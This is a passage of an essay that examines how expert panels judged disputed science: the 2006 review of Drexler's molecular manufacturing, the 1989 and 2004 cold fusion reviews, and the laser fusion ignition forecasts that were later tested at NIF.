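The committee acknowledged that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing "make use of accepted scientific knowledge". But experimenters had not demonstrated many of the key ideas, so feasibility was hard to evaluate. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such systems would achieve, their error rates, speed or energy efficiency, or the best way to build them. Researchers could use computer models to show that a structure would be stable if it existed, but not to find out how to make it, so the arguments did "not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan".

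The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to contemporary studies of space elevators. Rockets reached space about half a century after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison fits whether Drexler was right or wrong.

Drexler thought the review sharply rebuked conventional opinion. In his 2010 post, he wrote that the committee had found that his analysis was based on accepted science and addressed the major technical questions, and that it had called for experiments. He conceded that the tone was skeptical but noted that the committee had described work still to be done and had not identified errors. Open Philanthropy also read the review as inconclusive and found no specific technical flaw in it. Keiper, in The New Atlantis, called Drexler's summary fair.

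That summary was generous, though. The committee gave no sign in those four pages that it had checked the calculations in *Nanosystems*, and an argument based on accepted science can still misapply it or omit something important. The committee also didn't quite say that Drexler had addressed the major questions. It reported that proponents had offered arguments on error rates, speed and efficiency, and it used the phrase "it is maintained" to distance itself from their claim that such systems could greatly outperform biology. It also reported that most nanoscale scientists and engineers thought it was too early to predict what these systems could ultimately do.

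Both sides could claim the verdict because it was about equally likely whether or not Drexler's factories were possible. In either case, a careful committee in 2006 would have found that nobody could predict their performance. The lack of an identified flaw is probably slight evidence in Drexler's favor, since experts at the workshop could have pointed one out, but its strength depends on how hard anyone looked.

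The committee's list of unknowns was more useful than its verdict. Drexler and Smalley had argued over whether Drexler's machines were physically possible. The committee instead listed quantities that experimenters could measure, so anyone who wanted to know ten or twenty years later whether the case for molecular manufacturing had improved would know which results to look up. It also recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations connected to the theoretical models, and suggested looking for proof-of-principle studies with some immediate value.

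The committee wrote that practical systems would need "a very low error rate" and "a very high speed" but set no thresholds for either, although Drexler had published figures it could have used. It didn't propose a first experiment either. It recommended that scientists define "some basic experimental steps", so a funder who wanted to follow this advice would first have had to work out what to fund.

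### What happened to the recommendation

The recommendation is also weaker in the report's summary than in the chapter. The chapter ends by describing the kind of research funding that would be most appropriate, while the summary says only that experimentation is appropriate, and none of its formal recommendations concerns molecular manufacturing. Drexler complained about this to Beckstead.

On the Foresight Institute's blog, Christine welcomed the report as "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" and hoped federal money would follow. In January 2010, Keiper wrote that no federal money had gone even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. Drexler knew of only one federal document that quoted the committee's conclusions, and he said the document wrongly presented them as being about self-assembly.

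In 2007 a project led by Battelle, which manages several US national laboratories, produced a technology roadmap, with Drexler as lead technical consultant. The roadmap was an attempt at the research plan that the committee had found missing. By Drexler's own account it had little visible impact, perhaps because it had the wrong sponsors, lacked influential participants and made diffuse recommendations.

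Open Philanthropy looked into the subject in 2015 because cheap, precise manufacturing might make dangerous weapons much easier to produce. Its staff called the inquiry shallow and relied mainly on conversations with five people, including Drexler. Nick Beckstead, who wrote it up, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford. The five generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, another proponent, thought that with enough money and agreement, it might take less than a decade to develop a form that could change society. The other three expected it to take longer. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of its feasibility, a position close to the committee's in 2006.

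Some of the interviews are more informative than the conclusion. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014), Marblestone, an MIT researcher, listed signs of progress to watch for, such as precise manufacturing in three dimensions, larger products and a wider range of raw materials.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, worked on the experiments closest to what Drexler had proposed, using scanning probe microscopes, which bring a very sharp tip up to a surface and can image or move single atoms. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he said that researchers had swapped a tin atom on a tip for a silicon atom in a surface, but that most work still consisted of sliding atoms and molecules across surfaces. Nobody had built a three-dimensional object while controlling the path of every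 atom. Moriarty thought that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible for a fairly narrow set of materials, and that silicon was more promising than diamond-like materials because large, flat, clean silicon surfaces are easier to prepare. His optimistic guess, which unlike the committee's verdict could be proved wrong, was that probes might build small three-dimensional objects in about 30 years.

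In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016), Drexler himself objected to probes because their reactions were unreliable and irreversible, so a single mistake in a long sequence would ruin the object. The committee had applied the same reasoning to self-assembly. He and Marblestone preferred to develop a tiny 3D printer made of biological molecules, and their estimates of a prototype's total cost ranged from $30 million to $100 million. The US Department of Energy helped pay for a workshop on the idea.

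### What experiments have now measured

The best recent data come from the approach that Drexler doubted. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Merkle, has published two sets of experiments in which a microscope guides chemical reactions mechanically. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company funded the work on placing carbon.

The researchers stand tall molecules on a silicon surface and lower a flat silicon chip toward them. Each molecule has two carbon atoms at its top, under an iodine cap. To place the carbon, they knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip to open a site. They remove the iodine and line up the molecule with the site. Then they switch off the voltage and lower the chip, going 50 trillionths of a meter deeper on each attempt, until a bond forms. When they pull the chip away, the carbon pair usually stays on it. They do all of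 this in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed a carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They arranged nine pairs in an X and attached new pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers, which succeeded 93%, 97%, 92% and 84% of the time. If the errors are independent, all four succeed about 70% of the time. At 93% per step, a sequence of 100 placements would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

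Smalley had predicted that pushing molecules together would mostly give the wrong reaction. In these experiments it mostly gave the right one, with no water and no enzyme, although the researchers had to prepare the site first. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts (about 54%), and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row.

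Blue and colleagues then redesigned the molecule, shortening its legs and replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom so that it would hold on to its carbon pair more tightly. Drexler had told Smalley that engineers would make this kind of adjustment. The redesigned molecule removed silicon in all 163 attempts. The researchers could also pick up stray silicon atoms that an earlier step had left on the surface, which they call "a preliminary form of error correction".

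Even with no failures in 163 attempts, the true failure rate could be almost 2%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the researchers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

The quantities that the committee listed in 2006 make it possible to compare these results with Drexler's design:

| Quantity | Drexler's design | Experiments published in 2026 |
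|---|---|---|
| Range of reactions | Enough to make metals, semiconductors, diamond and organic products | Adding carbon pairs, extending carbon chains, removing hydrogen or silicon atoms |
| Error rate | As low as that of digital switching in a computer | 3% to 16% per carbon transfer on prepared silicon |
| Speed | Over a million operations per device per second | A new microscope image after each attempt, and a new molecule for each carbon pair |
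| Energy efficiency | Better than biological systems | Not measured |

Smalley's list of reliable reactions now has only a few entries. The results on errors are much better than anyone would have expected ten years earlier from Drexler's own remarks about probes, but they still fall well short of what a factory would need. Speed may be the harder problem, because one microscope controls one reaction at a time, and Drexler's factory would need quadrillions of devices working in parallel.

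## Judging disputed experiments: the cold fusion reviews of 1989 and 2004

The SENS judges and the molecular manufacturing committee had to assess plans that nobody had tried. Laboratories around the world had already tried cold fusion, and they disagreed about the results. The US Department of Energy asked outsiders to review the evidence in 1989 and again in 2004. The 1989 panel used a short calculation to rule out the most obvious explanation for the reported heat. The 2004 reviewers answered several questions, and some people who summarized their work reported only one answer.

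### The claim and the charge

On March 23, 1989, two chemists, Stanley Pons of the University of Utah and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton, announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a glass jar. They had run an electric current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. The current drove deuterium into an electrode made of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen unusually well. They reported more heat than the electricity could account for, a surplus of 5% to 111% of the power they put in, and thought only a nuclear process could explain it.

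Nuclei have a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only when forced extremely close together. In stars, temperatures of millions of degrees force them together. Physicists had spent 30 years and perhaps $10 billion trying to achieve fusion with magnets and lasers, according to Physics Today's *Fusion in a Flask*, and had not produced useful energy. Pons and Fleischmann's apparatus would have fitted into a freshman chemistry laboratory.

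The University of Utah's president soon suggested that Congress contribute $25 million to $40 million toward a cold fusion institute. President Bush wanted a briefing, so Energy Secretary James Watkins sent him Glenn Seaborg, a nuclear chemist and former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg admitted that he was baffled and urged Watkins to appoint a committee.

The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) reprints the letter in which Watkins asked the board to review the experiments and theory, identify research that could show "what physical, chemical, or other processes may be involved", and recommend a direction for the department's own research. This was a better question than the one in the SENS Challenge, because it didn't decide in advance who would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. It also allowed the board to conclude that the heat was real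 but didn't come from fusion.

### What the 1989 panel did

The board's panel had 23 members, most of them chemists and physicists. Its two chairmen were John Huizenga, a professor of chemistry and physics at the University of Rochester, and Norman Ramsey, an atomic clock pioneer who won a Nobel Prize shortly before the panel finished. One member, Mark Wrighton of MIT, led a group that had looked for excess heat and found none, and its result was part of the evidence the panel considered.

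Over about six months, the panel held five public meetings, and some of its members visited six laboratories, including those of Pons and several others who had reported excess heat. The visitors never saw a cell whose operators claimed it was producing excess heat at the time. During the visit to Texas A&M University, one group that had publicly confirmed the Utah result in April retracted its confirmation.

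Panel members also collected unpublished reports and private communications, in which 11 groups reported heat or bursts of heat in some cells and 13 reported none. In published or submitted papers, five groups reported excess heat and 13 reported none. Many of the unpublished results were preliminary and deserved less weight, but someone who had read only the papers would have thought the evidence was more one-sided than it was.

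The panel couldn't settle the matter by counting laboratories, so it looked at how researchers measured the heat. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen gas, which takes energy. In an open cell the gases escape and carry this energy away, so researchers corrected for the loss by adding 1.527 volts times the current to the heat they measured. At a current of one ampere, the correction is about 1.5 watts. Most of the reported surpluses were much smaller than the correction. If some of the gas recombined inside the cell, it would release its energy there as chemical heat, and a researcher who assumed that all of it had escaped would record a surplus that didn't exist.

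A closed cell avoids this problem because a catalyst turns the gases back into heavy water, so no correction is needed. Most experimenters who used closed cells found no excess heat. This made recombination and calibration errors a plausible explanation for many, though not all, of the positive results. Some groups had reported sudden bursts of heat that the panel could not attribute to measurement errors alone, and it said nobody understood them.

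### How many neutrons a watt requires

The panel's strongest argument didn't depend on who had measured heat correctly. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they almost always do so in one of two ways, which are about equally common. One produces helium-3 and a neutron and releases 3.27 MeV of energy (an MeV, or million electronvolts, is a unit physicists use for single nuclear reactions). The other produces tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and a proton, and releases 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so a watt of heat from this kind of fusion requires

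$$\frac{1\ \text{joule per second}}{5.8\times 10^{-13}\ \text{joules per reaction}} \approx 1.7\times 10^{12}\ \text{reactions per second}$$

Half of these reactions produce a neutron, so a cell giving off one watt of fusion heat should emit almost a trillion neutrons every second. Neutrons pass easily through a glass jar, and detectors can pick up very small numbers of them.

Pons and Fleischmann had reported neutrons, but about a billion times too few for the heat they claimed. A group at MIT showed, in a published exchange with them, that even these neutrons were an artifact of their apparatus. Other University of Utah researchers then monitored several running cells in Pons's laboratory for 67 hours. They saw nothing above background, and calculated that no cell was emitting more than one neutron per second.

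A calorimeter could easily be wrong by 10%, but nobody's neutron detector was undercounting by a factor of a billion. The argument also didn't depend on failed replications, because the discrepancy was already in the original announcement. In terms of likelihood ratios, the neutron count was very strong evidence against one hypothesis, that ordinary deuterium fusion was producing the heat, because such fusion would have produced far more neutrons.

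Cold fusion's defenders had several possible replies, and the panel worked through them:

- Perhaps, inside palladium, nearly all the fusion produces tritium instead of neutrons. This would require the balance between the two reactions to shift by a factor of more than a million. Even then, the fast tritium nuclei would hit other deuterium nuclei and produce about 100 million neutrons per second for each watt.
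- Perhaps the nuclei fuse into helium-4, which normally happens about once in ten million reactions. This reaction gives off a powerful gamma ray, which nobody had detected.
- Perhaps the metal somehow absorbs the energy of the gamma ray as heat. Helium should still have built up, at about 260 billion atoms per second per watt, and no one had yet found any in the electrodes. One early report of helium had turned out to be contamination from the air.

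Cold fusion also faced a theoretical objection. Deuterium nuclei sit about 0.17 nanometers apart in palladium, more than twice as far apart as in ordinary deuterium gas, so the metal does not squeeze them together as people had hoped. The panel estimated that even in the gas, an amount of deuterium with the mass of the sun would undergo about one fusion a year.

None of this excludes a nuclear reaction that physicists have never seen, which is what Pons and Fleischmann had proposed as the source of most of the heat. The panel could argue against such a reaction only on the grounds that it would have to break several well-tested rules at once. That is a good reason to think it unlikely, but it is weaker than a measurement. By 2004 the leading proponents had accepted this distinction between known and unknown reactions. Hagelstein, McKubre and colleagues (2004) wrote in *New Physical Effects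 in Metal Deuterides* that the heat was not consistent with conventional deuterium fusion or any other textbook reaction.

### What the 1989 panel concluded

The panel found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would be a useful source of energy, or that the reported heat came from a nuclear process. It also considered a separate, much more modest claim by Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, who had reported no heat but a few neutrons, at a rate barely above background. The neutrons would have been scientifically interesting if confirmed, but more sensitive experiments had failed to find them. The panel called the overall evidence for a new nuclear process "not persuasive". Ramsey told Physics Today that the wording was deliberate: "That's not to say it's untrue."

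On the last day of meetings, Ramsey persuaded his colleagues to add a preamble, most of which he wrote, explaining why cold fusion was so hard to disprove. Even its strongest proponents agreed that the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failed replication as "merely not working for unknown reasons". But a single short episode of real cold fusion would be revolutionary. The panel therefore declined to say that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

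This admission is important because it makes the 26 groups' failure to find heat much weaker evidence against cold fusion than it seemed. If a cell usually fails even when cold fusion is real, one more failure is nearly as likely under either hypothesis. The neutron calculation didn't have this weakness.

The panel advised against a special program or research center, but it was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments funded through the usual channels. It recommended that researchers use closed cells, exchange materials, estimate their errors carefully, and look for fusion products in the same cell and at the same time as the heat. Someone planning a decisive experiment could have started from this list. The molecular manufacturing committee later offered less guidance of this kind.

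Most scientists took the verdict as a refutation. The MIT physicist Peter Hagelstein, a proponent, told Scientific American in *Back to Square One* that scientists had decided cold fusion "was basically dead". In their conference slides *DoE Review*, McKubre, Hagelstein and colleagues (2004) described the 1989 report as not wrong but "hasty and premature", and "unfortunately interpreted".

The charge of haste is partly fair. The panel's draft that July already advised against special programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*, and Pons and Fleischmann didn't publish a full account of their heat measurements until a year later. More time might have helped the panel evaluate the heat, but the expected neutrons would still have been missing.

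### The second review

In November 2003, four proponents of cold fusion met James Decker, the deputy director of the Energy Department's Office of Science. One of them, a former judge named Randall Hekman, knew the Energy Secretary, and he told Physics Today that this had "opened the door" (*DOE Warms to Cold Fusion*, 2004). Decker agreed to a new review.

The proponents had wanted a comprehensive, public and transparent inquiry that they could help design, but the Department of Energy treated their evidence much as it would treat a grant application. The proponents wrote a document on the best results since 1989 and chose a few papers to accompany it. Nine scientists had about a month to review the material by mail. Nine others received the mail reviewers' anonymous comments and then heard six research groups present their work on August 23, 2004. (McKubre and colleagues list 11 reviewers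 at the talks.) Each reviewer wrote separate comments, and department staff used the 18 sets of comments to write the *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004), which misdates the original claim to 1987.

The 2004 reviewers visited no laboratories and relied mainly on evidence that one side had selected. They also never had to agree on a joint verdict. This usefully preserved their disagreements, but it gave the staff who wrote the summary a lot of influence over what the public would hear.

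The proponents made a more specific case than Pons and Fleischmann had in 1989, claiming that the heat depended on how much deuterium the palladium had absorbed. In 49 results from SRI International, the research institute where McKubre worked, excess heat appeared in none of the 19 cases where the electrode stayed below 0.9 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, in all 15 where it reached 0.95, and in about half of those in between.

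If this pattern held, it would solve the problem Ramsey had identified. A failed replication at a ratio of 0.8 would be weak evidence, but a failure at 0.95 would count against cold fusion, because the proponents had said in advance that the experiment should work at that ratio. One reviewer doubted that Pons and Fleischmann's electrodes had even reached 0.9. If they hadn't, then by this pattern Pons and Fleischmann shouldn't have seen any heat.

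The dossier also contained evidence of helium, the product that was missing in 1989. The proponents reported that the amount of helium rose with the heat and was generally within a factor of two of what fusion into helium-4 would produce.

### What the reviewers answered

In *Mail Review Charge Letter*, Dehmer and Kovar (2004) asked the department's reviewers to evaluate the evidence for nuclear reactions at low energies, and to say whether it was conclusive and whether there was a scientific case for continuing the work. The department's summary splits the answer to the first request in two, one part on the heat and one on whether it was nuclear, because reviewers could believe in the heat without believing that it was nuclear.

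| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Part 1: Do the cells produce excess power? | Approximately evenly split |
| Part 1: Is there good evidence of nuclear reactions? | Of those who commented, two-thirds did not find the evidence conclusive, one was convinced, and the rest were somewhat convinced |
| Part 2: Has anyone conclusively shown that such reactions occur? | Mostly no; one reviewer said yes, and several didn't address the question |
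| Part 3: Is there a case for more research? | Nearly all thought agencies should consider good individual proposals; none recommended a dedicated federal program |

The split over heat is the most surprising of these answers. The 1989 panel did not find the evidence for steady excess heat convincing, but about half of the 2004 reviewers did. This change may not reflect better evidence, since the 2004 reviewers were mostly different people and were reading a case that proponents had written. Still, the split was some evidence that the heat measurements were harder to dismiss than most scientists assumed.

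The skeptical half pointed out that a cell can give off extra power for a while without producing extra energy over the whole experiment, if it stored energy earlier. They also noted that the surplus was often only a few percent of the input power, so a small calibration error could produce it. Most reviewers, including those who accepted the evidence for excess heat, thought the effect was still not repeatable and hadn't grown in over a decade.

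The lack of growth matters because experimenters who understand a real effect can usually learn to produce more of it. Before the review, Allen Bard, a chemist who had served on the 1989 panel, told Physics Today that reproducing the old results would not be good enough, but that ten times as much heat, along with some understanding of it, "would be interesting". McKubre and colleagues list him among the reviewers who attended the talks. A reviewer's standard is rarely on record before the verdict, and the proponents fell short of this one.

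The answer to the third part sounds the most encouraging but is the least informative, because almost any scientist would agree that agencies should consider a well-designed proposal on an open question, whether or not they expect it to find anything. The reviewers' specific suggestions were more useful. They recommended studying deuterium-loaded metals with modern methods and using state-of-the-art detectors to look for particles from thin foils. Several added that more experiments like those of the previous 15 years would probably reveal little.

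### How summaries lost the answers

Physics Today's *Cold Fusion Gets Chilly Encore* (2005) began by reporting the department's conclusion that claims of cold fusion were "no more convincing today than they were 15 years ago", and mentioned the split over heat further down. A press report from the time, preserved as Resilience's *Evidence on Cold Fusion Remains Inconclusive, New Review Finds* (2004), gave the two-thirds figure but didn't mention that about half of the experts accepted the evidence for heat.

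Sympathetic writers made the opposite mistake. Lietz (2005), in *Second Chance for Cold Fusion*, published on a site that covers the field favorably, reported that half of the experts found the evidence for excess power compelling, and then wrote, "In other words: cold fusion could actually be real." But an expert could accept the excess power without accepting that fusion caused it. Lietz did report later in the article that most reviewers weren't convinced of nuclear reactions.

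Both versions leave out the reviewers who accepted the heat but not the nuclear explanation. If all 18 reviewers answered both questions, about nine accepted the heat and six were at least somewhat convinced of nuclear reactions, so roughly three or more must have held this intermediate position. They might have been the most interesting to hear from, since they thought there was something to explain but doubted the leading explanation.

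The department contributed to the confusion by ending its report with the statement that the reviewers' conclusions were "similar to those found in the 1989 review". That is accurate about nuclear reactions and funding but not really about heat. Scientific American gave the two answers separately, in consecutive sentences, so the distinction could be explained briefly to general readers.

Hagelstein told Scientific American that he disputed the report's numbers and that it played down the reviewers' optimism. Readers can check the numbers because the department gave the proponents the 18 individual reviews, without the reviewers' names, and the proponents released them. Beaudette (2005), in *Response to the DOE/2004 Review of Cold-Fusion Research*, counted half of the reviewers as recognizing some evidence of low-energy nuclear reactions. This may not contradict the department, since a reviewer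 can see some evidence for a claim and still find it inconclusive. Beaudette, who had written a book defending cold fusion, also calculated that two-thirds of the reviewers accepted the evidence for heat if those who could be identified as nuclear physicists were left out. Excluding reviewers after seeing their answers is not a fair way to count. Still, electrochemists are more likely to be skilled at measuring heat, so it would have helped if the department had broken down each answer by field.

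### The proponents' complaints

Nearly all the detailed criticism of the 2004 review comes from people who believe in cold fusion or are sympathetic to it, but some of that criticism is good.

Beaudette objected that the reviewers came from outside the field and didn't know its key experiments, whereas journals send papers on conventional fusion to other fusion researchers. But nearly everyone who worked on cold fusion in 2004 already believed in it, since those who didn't had left, so a panel drawn from the field would probably have approved of the evidence whether or not it was sound. Beaudette's objection about time is more persuasive. By his account, dedicated scientists needed months of study to appreciate the heat measurements, and the reviewers had a few weeks or a day of talks.

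Kowalski (2004), in *Open letter to the DOE and its team of 18 scientists*, asked whether the reviewers had been offered visits to laboratories and whether any of them had tried to repeat selected experiments. Kowalski, a retired physics teacher who was working on cold fusion, was disappointed that they had not done experiments and would have preferred to wait another year for a clearer answer. This seems to be the strongest complaint, because the central disagreement was over whether particular measurements were right, and reading could not fully settle that. The 1989 panel had at least visited laboratories.

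Beaudette also thought the reviewers demanded too much reproducibility. He pointed out that the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep had only one live birth from more than 200 attempts, and nobody called it bad science. But anyone who doubted that result could examine Dolly, whereas an episode of excess heat leaves behind only a record from the instrument whose accuracy is in question. Beaudette's proposed rule that failed experiments refute nothing would also prevent any experiment from counting against cold fusion.

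The most specific complaint is about helium. The department reported that the proponents had found helium in five of 16 electrolytic cells producing excess heat, and some reviewers saw this as a sign of inconsistency. The advocacy site Cold Fusion Now argues in *Did the 2004 US DoE review reject cold fusion?* that this misreads the dossier. It says that the 16 cells were not electrolytic and that the dossier gave heat data for only one of them. The site also blames the proponents, calling that part of the dossier "seriously defective".

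The dossier had better evidence than this, from experiments by the electrochemist Melvin Miles. Eight gas samples from periods of excess heat contained helium, and six control samples did not. If the helium had been distributed at random among the 14 samples, the chance of a perfect match would have been 1 in 3,003, so luck is a poor explanation. Contamination is harder to rule out. The samples contained 1 to 10 parts of helium per billion, and air contains about 5,200, so a sample with 0.02% to 0.2% air would give the same reading. But leaks could explain the pattern only if more air got into the samples from hot periods, which is possible only if researchers handled those samples differently or the cells differed. Hagelstein and colleagues acknowledged that helium might have passed through the walls of the vessels, and treated the early results as only suggestive. They put more weight on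 later experiments with sealed metal vessels.

The department's summary doesn't mention Miles's experiments. A written exchange like the one in the SENS Challenge might have exposed both the omission and the apparent misreading. The reviewers could ask the presenters for more documents after the talks, but the proponents had no chance to correct the department's summary before it came out.

### The tests that followed

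Very little changed at first. McKubre reported "a huge upswing in interest" in funding, but Decker said the department had always been willing to consider good proposals. Hagelstein noted that without a dedicated program, cold fusion researchers would have to apply to programs that could reject their proposals as out of scope. When Scientific American asked Decker whether this meant nothing had changed since 1989, he replied, "I think that may be a fair comment."

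The first large new effort began in 2015, when Google started funding a group of about 30 researchers at several institutions. The company spent about $10 million. Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues (2019) reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* that they had found no evidence of the effect. They had tried loading palladium with deuterium, heating metal powders with hydrogen, and bombarding palladium with deuterium from a plasma.

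This counts against cold fusion more than most earlier failures, because the researchers had money and good instruments, and they weren't trying to debunk it but had started from the possibility that scientists had dismissed it too early. However, they had trouble making stable palladium samples with very high concentrations of deuterium, which proponents had said in 2004 were essential. Proponents could therefore still say that the team hadn't tested the real claim, though a well-funded team's difficulty in meeting the conditions doesn't help their case.

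The Energy Department returned to the subject through ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy research. ARPA-E's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021), a set of slides from a November 2021 workshop, listed excess heat as the observation and deuterium fusion as the hypothesis, separating two things that press reports had conflated. In 2023 the agency awarded $10 million to eight projects, a small dedicated program that neither earlier review had recommended. One team, at the University of Michigan, set out to measure heat and nuclear products together, as the 1989 panel had advised.

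A 2025 experiment showed that loading palladium with deuterium in an electrochemical cell can increase fusion, though not in the way that Pons and Fleischmann claimed. Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, from a group led by Berlinguette, describe it in *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (Nature, 2025). They fired deuterium ions at a piece of palladium, where some fused with deuterium already in the metal, and counted the neutrons that came out. When they used an electrochemical cell to load more deuterium into the other side of the palladium, the fusion rate rose by about 15%.

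The experiment produced ordinary fusion, with the usual neutrons, because an electric field accelerated the ions to high speed. The extra loading gave the ions more deuterium to hit. The experiment didn't test whether a cell produces excess heat by itself, and the apparatus used far more energy than the fusion released.

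## Verdicts that can now be checked: laser fusion, machine translation and early AI

Later events have settled much of what the panels on laser fusion, machine translation and early AI argued about. It is too early to judge the committee that reviewed Drexler's factory, because nobody has built the factory or shown that it can't be built. It is similarly too early to judge cold fusion's reviewers.

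Reviewers can judge four things about a program: how good the work is so far, whether the current method can succeed, when researchers will reach the goal, and whether anyone can reach it. People tend to confuse these judgments, so a panel that only called the work poor may be remembered for calling the goal impossible.

### Laser fusion

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses a very large laser to start fusion in a tiny capsule of fuel. Its 192 beams heat a gold-coated cylinder about a centimeter tall, which gives off X-rays (Harris 2017, *The long road to ignition*). The X-rays blast away the outside of the capsule, and the recoil crushes the rest inward. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, fusion heats it further and the burn spreads. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, because weak spots in the capsule grow and can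 tear it apart.

The National Research Council's *Second Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1990) gave the first forecast with a date. Its 17-member committee believed that scientists could achieve ignition by the end of the decade, using a laser of a few megajoules that might cost less than $400 million. The committee based this on laboratory experiments, better theory and a series of underground tests that had shown the basic concept was sound. Its conditions were that Livermore first spend three or four years meeting a list of physics milestones on its existing laser, Nova, and that the government wait until then to decide whether to build a bigger one.

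The same chairman, Steven Koonin of Caltech, led the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997), which considered whether NIF was ready for construction. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, Livermore had changed its target design and no longer met several milestones that it had met with the old one. Another milestone required a convergence ratio (a measure of how far the capsule shrinks) of 20, but experimenters had reached 10. The committee decided that no existing laser could meet this milestone, and that meeting it would not add enough confidence to justify a delay. It found no "show stoppers" and called ignition "likely, but not guaranteed". It defined ignition as fusion producing more energy than the laser delivers to the target.

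The committee's reasoning may have been sound, but a milestone that reviewers waive when researchers miss it doesn't protect anyone's money. The committee also expected the builders to finish in 2003 for $1.148 billion. They finished in March 2009 for $3.5 billion, according to Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?*

The best forecast came from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. Livermore planned to attempt ignition in 2010, and the government asked JASON five questions about the plan, the last of which was how likely it was to succeed that year. In *NIF Ignition*, Hammer, Bildsten and colleagues (2005) answered that success in the early attempts was possible but unlikely. The laser would be limited to 1 megajoule at first, which left almost no margin for error. They also worried that the hot gas inside the cylinder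 would interfere with the beams, and that the capsule would implode unevenly. They found nothing that ruled out ignition, but thought it would probably take further experiments at energies up to the laser's design value of 1.8 megajoules.

Hammer and colleagues also recommended a standing committee of reviewers, because one-off panels don't last long enough to build trust or follow a program's progress. Livermore took four years to set one up. GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, complained in 2010 that the committee reported to Livermore's own director and would mainly review ignition work after it was done.

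### After the failed campaign

Livermore's formal ignition campaign ended in September 2012 without ignition. That May, the Energy Department had asked ten reviewers, one of them from Livermore, for the probability of ignition by the end of the year. This was a good question, but *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) gives only their joint answer, "highly unlikely", and none of the individual numbers. Several reviewers were optimistic about the next few years, but some thought the results cast doubt on whether NIF had enough energy to ignite a capsule at all.

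The reviewers reported that the best computer simulations had predicted the capsules would ignite or come close, yet the capsules had reached only about 10% of the target value on the program's own index of performance. The design called for implosions at 370 kilometers per second, but above about 300, material from the capsule's shell mixed into the fuel and reduced the yield. The simulations had missed this, so the reviewers considered them of limited use for choosing the next experiments.

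Later panels were more cautious about whether NIF would ever succeed. A 13-member group that reviewed the campaign in December 2012 found too many uncertainties to predict the outcome, according to Nuclear News (2013). A separate National Academies committee thought the missed deadline did not reduce the long-term technical prospects for this kind of fusion energy. By 2016 officials were more pessimistic. A government review quoted in Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) said the question was "if" NIF in its current form would reach ignition, "not when". The same review, as quoted in Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016), called ignition unlikely within one or two years and uncertain over the next five.

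This pessimism was understandable, because a shot in late 2013 had yielded about 14 kilojoules, less than 1% of the laser's energy. But a shot in August 2021 yielded 1.3 megajoules, up from a previous record of 170 kilojoules, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023), and fusion released about 3.15 megajoules, which met the 1997 definition of ignition.

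The yields have kept rising. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports a record of 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light in April 2025, a gain of just over 4. This gain excludes the far larger amount of electricity the laser uses. Damage to the optics has since forced the laboratory to limit the laser temporarily to 1.9 megajoules. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF director Brunton (2026) describes an upgrade that he expects to produce more than 30 megajoules per shot, starting in 2032 if it is funded.

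The 1997 committee was right that NIF could ignite a capsule, and ignition came at an energy within the range it had considered. But it trusted the computer models too much, thinking they agreed well with the data. The 1990 committee was right about the size of laser required, but its date for ignition was about 22 years too early and its cost estimate was far too low.

Stephen Bodner, who had run a rival laser fusion program at the US Naval Research Laboratory, made the opposite mistake. In 1995 he predicted that instabilities and magnetic fields would prevent the even implosions that ignition requires. After the 2016 review, he told Physics Today that it had taken 21 years and many billions of dollars to vindicate him. Uneven implosions had been a large part of the problem, but Livermore's researchers eventually made them even enough for ignition.

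### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated some 60 carefully chosen Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. One organizer thought machine translation might be practical within five years. After ten years and about $20 million in spending, US agencies still had nothing that could replace a translator, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice.

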